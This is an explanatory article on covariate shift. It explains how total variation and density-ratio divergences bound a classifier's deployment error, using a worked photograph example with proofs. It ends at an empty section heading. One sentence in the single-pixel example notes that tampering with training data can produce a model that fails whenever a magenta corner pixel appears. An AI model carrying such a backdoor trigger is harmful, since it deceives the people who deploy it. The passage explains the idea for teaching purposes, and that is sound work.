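# Total variation and related distances as measures of covariate shift between training and deployment data

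## What covariate shift is and what a distance should tell us

A supervised machine learning model learns from example inputs, such as photographs or patient records, that are each paired with the correct label. Its developer then deploys it on new, unlabeled inputs. Textbook methods assume that the training and deployment data follow the same probability distribution, but often they do not, for example because a hospital changes its scanner or spammers change their wording. Researchers call any such mismatch *dataset shift*. The most studied kind is *covariate shift*, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between an input and its label does not.

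A distance is a number that measures how far apart two distributions are. Statisticians and computer scientists have proposed many distances, and developers use them to judge a shift before any labels arrive. Some developers only need to know that something has changed, while others need an upper bound on how much the model's performance could drop, or an estimate of its current accuracy. How useful a distance is depends on what the developer needs it for.

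### Two distributions and one classifier

The *source distribution*, P, is the distribution of inputs on which the developer trained the model. The *target distribution*, Q, is the distribution of inputs in deployment. For example, suppose that photographs come in four kinds (day, dusk, night and snow) and that a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of several classes, makes mistakes at a different rate on each kind. Q′ is the target distribution for a second possible deployment, in which the camera works only by day.

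| Kind of photograph | Share under P | Share under Q | Share under Q′ | Classifier's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1 | 2% |
| Dusk | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 5% |
| Night | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 20% |
| Snow | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 60% |

A model's *error* on a distribution is its average loss there. If a wrong label costs 1 and a right one costs 0, the average loss is simply the probability of a mistake. *Source error* is the error on P and *target error* the error on the deployment distribution. To compute either, weight the mistake rate on each kind by the share of that kind:

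- on P: 0.7 × 2% + 0.2 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% + 0 × 60% = 4.4%
- on Q: 0.4 × 2% + 0.2 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% + 0.2 × 60% = 17.8%
- on Q′: 1 × 2% = 2%

Moving from P to Q quadruples the error, and snow alone accounts for 12 of the 17.8 points. Moving from P to Q′ cuts the error by more than half. The arithmetic assumes that only the mixture changes, so a night photograph in deployment looks like one in training and people label it the same way.

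The *support* of a distribution is the region of inputs to which it gives positive probability. P has day, dusk and night in its support, Q has all four kinds, and Q′ has only day. A developer can measure the rates of 2%, 5% and 20% by testing the classifier on source photographs that were not in the training set, but cannot measure the 60% rate with any amount of source data, because P contains no snow.

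Real photographs vary continuously instead of falling into four kinds, and any one exact image has probability zero, so statisticians work with a *density*, the probability per unit of volume around a point. Adding up the density over a region gives the region's probability. The *density ratio* at an input is the density under Q divided by the density under P, or how many times more likely the input is in deployment than in training. For discrete kinds, we divide the shares instead, so the ratio for night photographs is 0.2/0.1 = 2. Snow photographs have a share of zero in training, so their ratio involves dividing by zero. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a section of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, treats the ratio at such points as infinite and notes that the usual corrections for covariate shift fail there.

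### Same rule, different inputs

Covariate shift is a difference between two datasets in the distribution of the inputs (covariates), while the distribution of labels given the input stays the same. In symbols, P(x) ≠ Q(x) while P(y | x) = Q(y | x), where x is the input and y the label. Hidetoshi Shimodaira coined the term for the title of a 2000 paper, *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. The paper's motivating cases were sample surveys and designed experiments, where the inputs that a researcher observes follow a different distribution from those in the whole population.

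Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, quote Shimodaira's sentence defining covariate shift, which mentions only the two input densities. The assumption that P(y | x) stays the same appears in the surrounding set-up, which may be part of why usage drifted. They found one paper with two conflicting definitions and another in which covariate shift occurs when P(y | x) *differs*, the reverse of the original sense. Their own definition restores the assumption that P(y | x) is unchanged, and most current work follows it.

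If the relation between inputs and outputs stays the same, it is not obvious why a model should perform worse when the inputs change. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, collects the early arguments on this point. Amos Storkey's opening chapter takes the case of predicting a person's risk of lung cancer in five years' time from recent smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke and how much, but not the risk for someone with given habits, so a model that has the true relation between habits and risk needs no correction.

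The trouble starts when the model cannot represent the true relation between x and y. In the same volume, Takafumi Kanamori and Shimodaira fit a straight line to data from the curve y = −x + x³ plus noise. The training inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, and the deployment inputs follow one with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3. Around 0.5 the curve reaches its minimum and turns upward, and the best line for the training data has a slope of 0.5. Around 0 the curve falls, and the best line for the deployment data has a slope of about −0.73. The relation between x and y is the same in both cases, but the line fitted to the training data slopes the wrong way in deployment. Weighting each training example by its density ratio brings the line close to the one that the deployment data would have given, but makes the estimate noisier. Shimodaira's paper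 shows that the unweighted fit is better when the model is correctly specified and there is plenty of data.

In *label shift*, which older literature calls prior probability shift, the share of each label changes but the distribution of inputs for a given label stays the same. Diagnosis is the standard example, because diseases cause symptoms. Suppose 80% of people with an infection cough, as do 10% of people without it. If an epidemic raises the infected share of the population from 10% to 50%, the infection still causes the same symptoms, but the probability that a coughing person has it rises from 47% to 89%. Label shift therefore usually changes P(y | x) too, and a method that assumes covariate shift will go wrong. The exception is when the input completely determines the label, in which case both descriptions can hold at once.

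In *concept shift*, the rule relating inputs to labels, P(y | x), changes, so the same input can call for a different label. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of soft drinks in the United States, where the right name for the same drink depends on the region. Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve the term *concept shift* for cases in which the input distribution stays the same. Other authors apply it to any change in P(y | x). This wider usage is more convenient because the inputs and the rule can change together. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set that mixed case aside because they consider it rarer than the others and impossible to solve, but how rare it is in deployment has to be measured.

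A distance between input distributions cannot detect a pure concept shift. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the extreme case, in which every cat is relabeled "dog" and every dog "cat". The images don't change, so every distance between the input distributions is zero, but a cat-and-dog classifier that was wrong 4% of the time is now wrong 96% of the time. Drawing conclusions about error from an input distance therefore requires an assumption about the labels.

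Covariate shift is the usual assumption, but it is weak on its own. Shai Ben-David, in the closing comments of the volume that Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues edited, called it "practically vacuous" unless one also restricts the possible labelling rules. Suppose every training input has the label 1, every deployment input has the label 0, and the two sets of inputs do not overlap. One fixed rule can produce both sets of labels, so covariate shift holds, yet a model that always answers 1 has an error of zero on the training inputs and 100% on the deployment inputs. This example is less contrived than it sounds for high-dimensional data, because the same exact input almost never appears in both samples.

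Chen and Xia (2026) point out in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that the source distribution P determines the label rule only on its support, where it has some probability. Outside that region, the rule under P can be anything, and so can its difference from the rule under Q. In the photograph example, the statement that snow pictures follow the same rule in training as in deployment has no content without an added assumption, such as that the rule varies smoothly from one kind of picture to the next.

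### Detecting, bounding and predicting

The simplest use of a distance is *detecting* a shift, which means deciding from a batch of deployment inputs whether Q differs from P at all. The standard tool is a two-sample test. The developer computes the distance between a sample of source inputs and a sample of deployment inputs, estimates how large that distance gets by chance when both samples come from the same distribution, and flags a shift if the observed value exceeds, say, 95% of the chance values. The test needs a distance that is zero when the distributions match and positive when they differ, and that can be estimated from a modest sample without noise hiding the difference. Its units don't matter because the threshold comes from the data.

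A good shift detector should raise an alarm on Q′, because the loss of all dusk and night photographs is a large change in the inputs. But the classifier's error has dropped from 4.4% to 2%, so an operator who took the model offline in response would make things worse. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström et al., 2026) calls shifts that do no damage benign, and objects to purely distributional monitors because they cannot separate benign shifts from harmful ones. An earlier paper with the same first author, *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui et al., 2025), specifies that when the inputs have changed, a monitor should raise an alarm if the model underperforms on them and stay quiet if it still works.

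That question is about error, so a test for difference cannot answer it alone. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a harmful shift as one that raises the model's expected loss too far above its nominal level. With a nominal error of 4.4% and a tolerance of five percentage points, Q is harmful and Q′ is not, however far Q′ lies from P. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) had already treated detecting a shift and judging its harm as separate tasks, in an experiment that covered several datasets and many artificial shifts. Two-sample tests on the outputs of a pretrained classifier detected shifts best, while models trained to tell source inputs from deployment inputs helped describe the shift and judge whether it was harmful.

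*Bounding* the target error means finding a ceiling that it cannot exceed. Chen and Xia describe the usual form of such results, in which target error is at most source error plus a measure of the shift. The distance must be in the same units as an error rate, so that the sum is also an error rate. The inequality must also hold for every classifier under consideration, including one whose mistakes all fall on the inputs that have become more common, because the developer cannot rule that classifier out without deployment labels. Any number from 17.8% up is a valid ceiling for the photograph classifier's error on Q, but a ceiling of 100% is useless, so the distance should be as small as the guarantee permits. The developer also has to be able to estimate every term from the available data, a condition that Chen and Xia say earlier bounds fail to meet. Total variation, the largest difference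 between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event, is the classic distance for this purpose.

An upper bound on error can be correct but too loose to show how well the model is doing. For the move to Q′, a bound of this form is above 4.4%, because the measure of shift is never negative, while the true error is 2%.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) considers an operator who must decide whether to switch to a fallback system when labels for recent predictions arrive late or incompletely. The operator needs to know how well the model is performing right now, so the task is to predict the target error. An estimate that is sometimes two points too high and sometimes two points too low is good enough for this decision, but one that is never too low and usually thirty points too high is not.

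A distance between P and Q cannot by itself determine how much a model's error will change, however well we estimate the distance. When the data shift from P to Q, the photograph classifier's error rises by 13.4 points. The error of a classifier that fails on every snow photograph and on nothing else rises from zero to 20%, and the error of one that fails on 5% of every kind of photograph does not change. P and Q are the same in all three cases, so any distance that depends only on them is the same too. To predict error, one also needs information about where the particular model fails, or else has to rely on an observed tendency for accuracy to fall as the distance grows across the models and shifts measured so far.

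*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* adds a second question for operators, which is which of several production problems is worth repairing. The same visible shift in the inputs can come from a real change in the population, which may call for retraining, or from a broken table in the data pipeline, which needs to be fixed. Neither the size of the distance nor an accurate estimate of the current error distinguishes the two causes.

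## Total variation distance and its bound on deployment error

The *total variation distance* between P and Q, written TV(P,Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is 0 when the two distributions are the same and 1 when their supports do not overlap. Because it is a difference between two probabilities, it has the same units as an error rate. Under covariate shift, a model's source error plus TV(P,Q) is an upper bound on its target error.

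### Four definitions that agree

An event is any set of inputs, such as "night or snow". For each kind of photograph, the table shows how much its share changes from P to each of the two deployment distributions, Q and Q′, and the smaller of the two shares in each comparison.

| Kind of photograph | Q − P | Smaller of P and Q | Q′ − P | Smaller of P and Q′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | −0.3 | 0.4 | +0.3 | 0.7 |
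| Dusk | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Night | +0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Snow | +0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |

P and Q differ most on the event made up of every kind whose share rises from P to Q. Night and snow together have probability 0.1 under P and 0.4 under Q, a difference of 0.3. Adding dusk to the event leaves the difference unchanged, and adding day shrinks it. Under Q′, only day's share rises, from 0.7 to 1, so the largest difference is again 0.3.

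TV is also half the sum of the absolute differences. The shares under each distribution add up to 1, so the total increase equals the total decrease, and the sum counts both. The sum is 0.3 + 0 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.6 for Q and 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.6 for Q′, so TV is 0.3 in both cases.

A third way to compute the total variation distance is to subtract the overlap, which is the sum of the smaller shares, from one. The overlap is 0.7 in both comparisons, so the distance is 0.3. Statisticians call this relation Scheffé's identity. Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms and Hardness for Estimating Statistical Similarity*, study the overlap in its own right and call it statistical similarity.

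The last definition uses pairs of draws. Suppose we draw one photograph from P and one from Q, and may link the two draws however we like, as long as each photograph taken alone still follows its own distribution. Probability theorists call such a scheme a *coupling*. TV is the smallest probability, over all couplings, that the two photographs differ (counting two photographs of the same kind as equal). One coupling that reaches 0.3 works like this:

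- With probability 0.7, draw one photograph from the overlap, with day, dusk and night in the proportions 4 : 2 : 1, and use it for both.
- With probability 0.3, make the source photograph a day one, and make the deployment photograph a snow one two times in three and a night one otherwise.

The source photograph is then a day photograph with probability 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, as P requires, and the deployment photograph shows snow with probability 0.2, as Q requires. No coupling can have fewer mismatched pairs, because night and snow make up 40% of deployment photographs but only 10% of source photographs. In at least 30% of pairs, therefore, the deployment photograph shows night or snow and the source photograph does not. For Q′, both photographs are day photographs in 70% of pairs, and in the other 30% a dusk or night photograph from the source is paired with a day photograph.

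For inputs that vary continuously, integrals of densities replace the sums, and the four definitions still agree. Some sources omit the factor of one half. The University of Pennsylvania's *Distribution Shift* (2024), a set of lecture slides on trustworthy machine learning, leaves it out, so the "total variation" between P and Q would be 0.6 under its definition. Anyone who takes a bound from one source and an estimate from another should check which convention each uses.

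### What the best domain classifier can achieve

A *domain classifier* is a model that a developer trains to tell whether an input came from P or from Q. Suppose we toss a fair coin, draw a photograph from P or from Q according to the result, and ask for a guess. The best strategy is to name whichever distribution gives the photograph more probability: P for day, Q for night and snow, and either one for dusk. Its accuracy is

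½ × (0.7 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.65.

Each number in the bracket is the larger of the two shares. For any input, the larger share plus the smaller share equals P(x) + Q(x), and these add up to 2 over all inputs. The larger shares therefore add up to 2 minus the overlap, which is 1 + TV, and so

accuracy of the best domain classifier = (1 + TV) / 2.

*Mimic and Classify* (2018), a paper on statistical tests of independence, lists the same fact as folklore, stating that the best domain classifier's error is ½ − ½ TV. No classifier therefore beats chance when TV is 0, and a perfect one exists when TV is 1.

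A trained domain classifier may be less accurate than the best possible one, so its accuracy gives a lower bound on TV: TV ≥ 2 × accuracy − 1. *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) proves this inequality. If a classifier is right 60% of the time on a balanced mix, TV is at least 0.2. If it is right only 50% of the time, TV may be small, or the classifier may be too weak to detect the difference. According to the University of Pennsylvania slides, low accuracy is a sign of a small shift only if the classifier has enough capacity.

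The mix has to be balanced. If nine in ten photographs come from P, a classifier that always answers "P" is right 90% of the time, and the best possible classifier reaches only 92%.

TV also describes how hard it is to tell whether a *single* input came from P or Q. Suppose the domain classifier receives ten independent photographs at once, all from P or all from Q. At least one shows snow with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89 under Q and never under P, so the TV between batches is at least 0.89. Bhattacharyya and colleagues prove that the overlap between batches of independent draws is at least the product of the individual overlaps, so the TV is at most 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97. The best accuracy therefore rises from 65% for one photograph to between 94% and 99% for ten. A shift with a modest TV can be easy to detect from a batch, but the deployed classifier's error still depends on how often individual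 inputs change.

### The bound under covariate shift

If the loss on each prediction is between 0 and 1, as it is when a mistake has a loss of 1 and a correct answer has a loss of 0, the bound follows in four steps.

1. Let L(x) be the model's average loss on input x, averaged over the labels that x can have. Under covariate shift the labels for x follow the same rule in P and Q, so L(x) is the same number for both.
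2. The source error is the sum of P(x) L(x) over all inputs, and the target error is the sum of Q(x) L(x). Subtracting one from the other, target error − source error = the sum of (Q(x) − P(x)) L(x).
3. For inputs that are less common in deployment, Q(x) − P(x) is negative, so their terms are negative or zero. Leaving them out cannot make the sum smaller.
4. For the remaining inputs, L(x) is at most 1, so replacing it with 1 cannot make the sum smaller either. The result is the sum of Q(x) − P(x) over the inputs that have become more common, which is TV.

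Therefore

target error ≤ source error + TV(P,Q).

Exchanging P and Q in the argument shows that source error is at most target error plus TV, so the two errors differ by at most TV.

Step 1 averages the loss over the labels so that only a function of the input remains, a common technique in work on covariate shift. *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* (2024) uses it to treat problems with and without labels in the same way. The covariate shift assumption has to hold only on the support of P. P contains no snow photographs, so the assumption places no constraint on them, but the bound holds whatever the rule for snow is. Snow contributes at most its whole share of 0.2 to the target error, and step 4 already counts that much.

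The largest possible gap grows in proportion to the range of the loss. *The Likelihood Encoder for Lossy Source Compression* (2014) includes the general result that the averages of a function under P and Q differ by at most TV times the width of the function's range. Suppose the loss is 10 for a missed pedestrian, 1 for a false alarm and 0 for a right answer. With TV = 0.3, the average loss can rise by as much as 3. If the loss has no upper limit, as with the cross-entropy that developers commonly use in training, TV does not limit the increase, because the loss on a few new inputs could be arbitrarily large.

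A version of the bound holds without assuming covariate shift, but it uses the TV between the joint distributions of inputs and labels. This distance is at least as large as the TV between the input distributions. The two are equal under covariate shift, when labels depend on inputs in the same way in training and deployment, so a developer can then use the input distance, which does not require deployment labels. *Domain Adaptation with Target Information via Doubly-Anchored Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) states the bound as a standard lemma and builds a more elaborate guarantee on it.

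### Ben-David and colleagues' Theorem 1

The best-known bound of this kind comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, who do not assume covariate shift. They study classification with two labels, 0 and 1. One function, f_P, gives the probability that a source input has the label 1, and another, f_Q, does the same for deployment inputs. In the notation used here, their Theorem 1 is

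target error ≤ source error + d₁(P,Q) + the smaller of E_P|f_P − f_Q| and E_Q|f_P − f_Q|,

where E_P and E_Q are averages over inputs from P and from Q. The distance d₁ is twice the largest difference over events, so d₁ = 2 TV. The last term measures how much the two labelling rules disagree. Under covariate shift it is zero.

The proof goes from the source error to the target error in two steps, through the model's error on *source* inputs scored against the *deployment* labelling rule.

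- First, change the labelling rule and keep the source inputs. The error can change by at most the average disagreement between the rules on source inputs, E_P|f_P − f_Q|.
- Then change the inputs and keep the deployment rule. Only the inputs differ now, so this is the covariate-shift problem again, and Ben-David and colleagues bound the change by d₁.

Taking the steps in the other order gives the average disagreement over deployment inputs instead, and the theorem uses the smaller of the two averages.

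The second step is looser than it needs to be. Ben-David and colleagues take the absolute difference between the densities at every input, which counts both increases and decreases in density from training to deployment. Only the increases can raise the error, so TV is enough. In their lecture slides on transfer learning, *Generic Analysis of Domain Adaptation by Divergence Notions*, Feng and Tian (2024) go through the same proof and get TV in place of 2 TV. For the photograph classifier on Q, this lowers the bound from 4.4% + 60% = 64.4% to 4.4% + 30% = 34.4%.

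Suppose the photographs have two possible labels and deployment reverses the label of every night photograph. The classifier's error on night photographs rises from 20% to 80%, and its error on Q becomes 29.8%. The source and deployment labelling rules disagree on 10% of source photographs and 20% of deployment photographs. The labelling term is the smaller of these, 10%, so the ceiling with TV is 4.4% + 30% + 10% = 44.4%. Without the labelling term, the ceiling would be 34.4%, which is still above the error in this example but isn't guaranteed to be in general.

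A developer without deployment labels cannot measure the labelling term. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) also objects that the labelling term in a later bound by Zhao and colleagues, which has the same form, can be undefined. If deployment includes snow and the source does not, E_Q|f_P − f_Q| depends on a source rule for snow that does not exist. The other average fails in the same way if the source contains inputs that deployment lacks. When both happen, neither average has a definite value, and a bad choice of rules for the missing inputs makes the bound useless. The problem seems to lie more in how the theorem is stated than in the inequality, which holds for any choice of those rules. One can therefore give each distribution the other's rule on the inputs it lacks. TV already counts those inputs as possible mistakes.

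Feng and Tian also use the bound to compare a model trained on source data with the best model the developer could have chosen. Let the *hypothesis class* H be the set of models from which the learner chooses. Suppose the learner picks the model in H with the lowest source error, while another model in H has the lowest target error. Under covariate shift, the chosen model's target error is at most its source error plus TV. Its source error is no higher than the other model's source error, which is at most that model's target error plus TV. Training on P instead of Q therefore raises target error by at most 2 TV, plus an allowance for the finite size of the training set. With TV = 0.3, the 2 TV term is 60 percentage points, so the bound is weak.

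### When the bound is exact

Step 3 of the proof is loose if the model makes mistakes on inputs that have become rarer, and step 4 is loose if it ever gives right answers on inputs that have become more common. A model that does neither meets the bound exactly. For the shift from P to Q, such a model is right on every day photograph and wrong on every night and snow photograph. Its answers on dusk photographs don't affect the gap, because their share stays at 0.2. If it is right on those too, its source error is 10%, its target error is 40%, and the gap is exactly TV.

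A model like this exists for any pair of distributions, so TV is the smallest bound that holds for every classifier. The factor of two in d₁ is therefore unnecessary, but improving on TV requires some information about the model.

The next table gives the bound for four classifiers. Since TV(P,Q) and TV(P,Q′) are both 0.3, each classifier has the same bound on both deployments.

| Classifier | Source error | Ceiling on target error | Error on Q | Error on Q′ |
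|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph classifier | 4.4% | 34.4% | 17.8% | 2% |
| Wrong on all night and snow photographs, right on the rest | 10% | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| Wrong on all snow photographs, right on the rest | 0% | 30% | 20% | 0% |
| Wrong on 5% of every kind | 5% | 35% | 5% | 5% |

The ceiling holds in all eight cases and is exact in one. It ranks the classifiers only by their source error, because TV does not depend on the model. On Q, the classifier with the lowest ceiling makes four times as many mistakes as the one that is wrong on 5% of every kind. The ceiling does not help in training either, because minimizing it is the same as minimizing the source error. The slides from the University of Pennsylvania make this point about a similar bound that uses another distance.

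### Equal distances, opposite results

The photograph classifier's error rises to 17.8% on Q and falls to 2% on Q′, though the two deployments are equally far from P. For Q, the bound of 34.4% is 16.6 points above the actual error. Of this gap, 0.6 points come from step 3, which ignores the reduction in error from having fewer day photographs. The other 16 points come from step 4, which counts every extra night or snow photograph as an error. The classifier is right on 80% of the extra night photographs and 40% of the extra snow photographs, and each group accounts for 8 points.

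On Q′ the same upper bound is 32.4 points too high. Only day photographs become more common, and the classifier is most accurate on those. The bound includes 30 points of added error for them, but they add only 0.6. The drop in dusk and night photographs also lowers the error by 3 points, which is not included in the bound.

This happens because TV measures the size of a shift but not its direction. By the *triangle inequality*, the distance from Q to Q′ is at most the distance from Q to P plus the distance from P to Q′, which is 0.6, and here it equals that maximum. Q and Q′ lie on opposite sides of P, since one has fewer day photographs than P and the other has only day photographs. A developer who knows only that the source error is 4.4% and TV is 0.3 can conclude only that the target error is between 0% and 34.4%.

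That range soon becomes too wide to be useful as TV grows. In a task with two equally common labels, random guessing has an error of 50%. For a model with a source error of 4.4%, the upper bound on deployment error exceeds 50% once TV passes 0.456, and exceeds 100% once TV passes 0.956.

Ben-David and colleagues raise two objections to the distance in their first theorem. It cannot be estimated accurately from finite samples without assumptions about the distributions, and it is too strict because it counts every event, including events that could never be the set of inputs that some model in H gets wrong. They therefore restrict the distance to events that matter for H. Feng and Tian also attribute the bound's looseness to counting events that don't matter for H.

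### One altered pixel

Suppose a camera's new software sets the top left pixel of every photograph to pure magenta, a value that pixel never has in the training data. Nothing else about the photographs changes, and people label them as before, so this is covariate shift. The event "the top left pixel is magenta" has probability 0 in training and 1 in deployment, so TV is 1, its largest possible value. The two distributions have zero overlap, and a domain classifier that checks only that pixel is always right.

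A classifier whose output does not depend on that pixel gives the same answers as before, so its error stays at 4.4%, while the bound is 104.4%. If the software alters only a fraction of the photographs, TV equals that fraction and the classifier's error is still 4.4%.

The bound is still correct here. A different classifier that answers wrongly exactly when the corner is magenta would have the same low source error but a target error of 100%. Someone can deliberately produce such a model by tampering with training data. TV does not depend on the classifier, so the bound has to hold for both. A developer who knows that the model ignores the corner can discard that pixel and measure TV on the remaining pixels, where it is 0 in this case.

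### Why no function of the input can increase TV

Discarding a pixel, shrinking an image, converting it to grey and running it through a neural network all apply a function to the input. The *data-processing inequality* states that, for any function g, the TV between the distributions of g(x) under P and under Q is at most TV(P,Q). As *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) puts it, transforming the data "can only reduce the ability to distinguish between two probability distributions".

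This follows from the first definition of TV. Any event about the output, such as "the grey image is dark", is also an event about the input, "g turns the input into a dark grey image", and has the same probability. TV between the output distributions is therefore a maximum over a subset of the input events, so it cannot exceed TV between the input distributions.

The inequality also covers functions that add random noise, provided the noise does not depend on whether the input came from P or Q. *Testing probability distributions using conditional samples* (2012) states it in this form. A quick proof uses a coupling that pairs inputs from P and Q so that they differ with probability TV. If both members of each pair receive the same noise, equal inputs give equal outputs, so the outputs differ no more often than the inputs do.

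A function lowers TV when it merges inputs that have become more common with inputs that have become less common. Suppose a function reports only whether a photograph is bright (day or snow), dusk or night. The share of bright photographs is 0.7 under P and 0.6 under Q, and the share of night photographs is 0.1 under P and 0.2 under Q, so the function lowers TV from 0.3 to 0.1. A function that merges night with snow leaves TV at 0.3, since both have become more common. An invertible function, such as one that turns an image upside down, never changes TV, because the inequality applies to both the function and its inverse.

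A domain classifier is a function with two possible outputs, so the lower bound its accuracy gives on TV is a case of the same inequality. Likewise, the TV between processed inputs is at most the TV between the raw inputs.

The smaller, processed distance can be used in the bound on target error only if covariate shift still holds after the processing. Suppose the photograph classifier computes its answer from the function above, which labels both day and snow photographs "bright". The processed TV is 0.1, so the bound would be 4.4% + 10% = 14.4%, but the true error on Q is 17.8%. Step 1 of the proof fails because the average loss on a "bright" photograph is 2% in training, where all of them are day photographs, and about 21% in deployment, where a third of them show snow.

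## Divergences based on the density ratio

Q and Q′ are at the same total variation (TV) distance from P, but the training data contain every kind of photograph that occurs under Q′ and lack the snow that occurs under Q. The density ratio w(x) = Q(x)/P(x) distinguishes the two cases. It is infinite for snow, whereas the corresponding ratio for Q′ is at most 1.43. Several standard measures of difference are averages of a function of this ratio. They are worse than TV at bounding the error of an arbitrary classifier, but some of them determine how much can still be learned about the deployment data from the training data.

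### One formula, many divergences

An *f-divergence* is the average of f(w(x)) over source inputs, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. If P and Q are the same, w is 1 everywhere and the divergence is zero. Because f is convex, the divergence is never negative. The function f determines how heavily each departure of w from 1 counts.

| Divergence | f(w) | Value for Q | Value for Q′ |
|---|---|---|---|
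| Total variation | abs(w − 1) / 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| KL(Q‖P) | w ln w | infinite | 0.357 |
| KL(P‖Q) | −ln w | 0.322 | infinite |
| Jensen-Shannon | ½ [w ln w − (1 + w) ln((1 + w)/2)] | 0.099 | 0.117 |
| Squared Hellinger | ½ (√w − 1)² | 0.129 | 0.163 |
| Chi-square, χ²(Q‖P) | (w − 1)² | infinite | 0.429 |

By convention, inputs with zero probability under P contribute their probability under Q times the limit of f(w)/w as w grows. That limit is ½ for TV, so snow contributes 0.2 × ½ = 0.1 to the total of 0.3. The limit is infinite for KL(Q‖P) and chi-square, so both divergences are infinite if Q contains any snow.

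The *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q(x)/P(x)) over deployment inputs, and KL(P‖Q) is the average of ln(P(x)/Q(x)) over source inputs. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*. The order matters:

- KL(P‖Q) = 0.7 ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.322
- KL(Q‖P) includes the term 0.2 ln(0.2/0), so it is infinite
- KL(Q′‖P) = 1 × ln(1/0.7) = 0.357

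KL(Q‖P) is finite only if P *covers* Q, meaning that P gives positive probability to everything that can occur in deployment. In the other order, KL(P‖Q) is 0.322, although the classifier's error quadruples under Q, and KL(P‖Q′) is infinite, although the error falls by more than half under Q′.

The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* is always finite because it compares P and Q with their midpoint, M = (P + Q)/2. It equals ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M) and is at most ln 2 (about 0.693). The *squared Hellinger distance*, H² = 1 − Σ√(P(x)Q(x)), lies between 0 and 1. Both are symmetric, so neither can be used to tell which distribution covers the other. Both are slightly larger between P and Q′ than between P and Q.

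The *chi-square divergence* is the sum of (Q(x) − P(x))²/P(x), which is also the variance of w over source inputs. The *Rényi divergences* form a scale on which several of these measures lie. For an order α other than 1,

D_α(Q‖P) = 1/(α − 1) × ln of the sum of Q(x)^α / P(x)^(α−1).

The Rényi divergence D_α(Q‖P) becomes KL(Q‖P) as α approaches 1, equals ln(1 + χ²) at α = 2, and approaches the logarithm of the largest density ratio as α goes to infinity. Higher orders give more weight to inputs where this ratio is largest, so D_α never decreases as α rises. Strictly, a Rényi divergence is a function of an f-divergence rather than an f-divergence itself.

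### Inequalities with total variation

Because TV is hard to calculate for many distributions, statisticians often bound it through one of the other divergences:

- *Pinsker's inequality*: TV ≤ √(KL/2)
- *The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality*: TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL))
- *Hellinger bounds*: H² ≤ TV ≤ √(H²(2 − H²))
- *Jensen-Shannon bounds*: TV²/2 ≤ JS ≤ TV × ln 2
- *Chi-square*: TV ≤ ½ √χ²

TV is symmetric, so the KL and chi-square inequalities hold with the two distributions in either order, and one can use whichever value is finite. For Q, where the true TV is 0.3, Pinsker's inequality with KL(P‖Q) = 0.322 gives TV ≤ 0.40, the Hellinger bound gives 0.49, and Bretagnolle-Huber gives 0.52. Pinsker's inequality is tighter than Bretagnolle-Huber while KL is below about 1.6, but it becomes useless at KL = 2, where it gives only TV ≤ 1, whereas the Bretagnolle-Huber bound stays below 1 for any finite KL.

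Replacing TV with one of these upper bounds still gives a valid upper bound on target error, but a looser one. For Q, Pinsker's inequality raises the bound from 34.4% to 4.4% + 40.1% = 44.5%. The looser bound can be worth accepting because KL and Hellinger are convenient to compute. KL adds over independent draws, 1 − H² multiplies over them, and both distances have simple formulas for normal distributions. For the batch of ten photographs discussed earlier, KL(P‖Q) is 10 × 0.322 = 3.22, so Bretagnolle-Huber gives a TV of at most 0.98. The Hellinger bounds place the same TV between 0.75 and 0.97.

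TV gives no upper bound on KL(Q‖P). KL(Q‖P) is infinite if Q gives even a tiny probability to inputs that P does not cover, so it can be infinite when TV is arbitrarily small.

Coverage allows a different kind of bound, which multiplies the source error instead of adding to it. Under covariate shift, the target error is the average of w(x)L(x) over source inputs, where L(x) is the model's average loss on x. If w is never larger than some number b, then

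target error ≤ b × source error.

For Q′, b is 1/0.7, so the ceiling is 4.4%/0.7 = 6.3%, compared with a TV ceiling of 34.4% and a true error of 2%. No finite b exists for Q. If w is unbounded but has finite variance, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives a weaker ceiling, √((1 + χ²) × source error), which is 25.1% for Q′. Both ceilings shrink to zero as the source error does, whereas the TV ceiling cannot fall below TV.

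### Importance weighting

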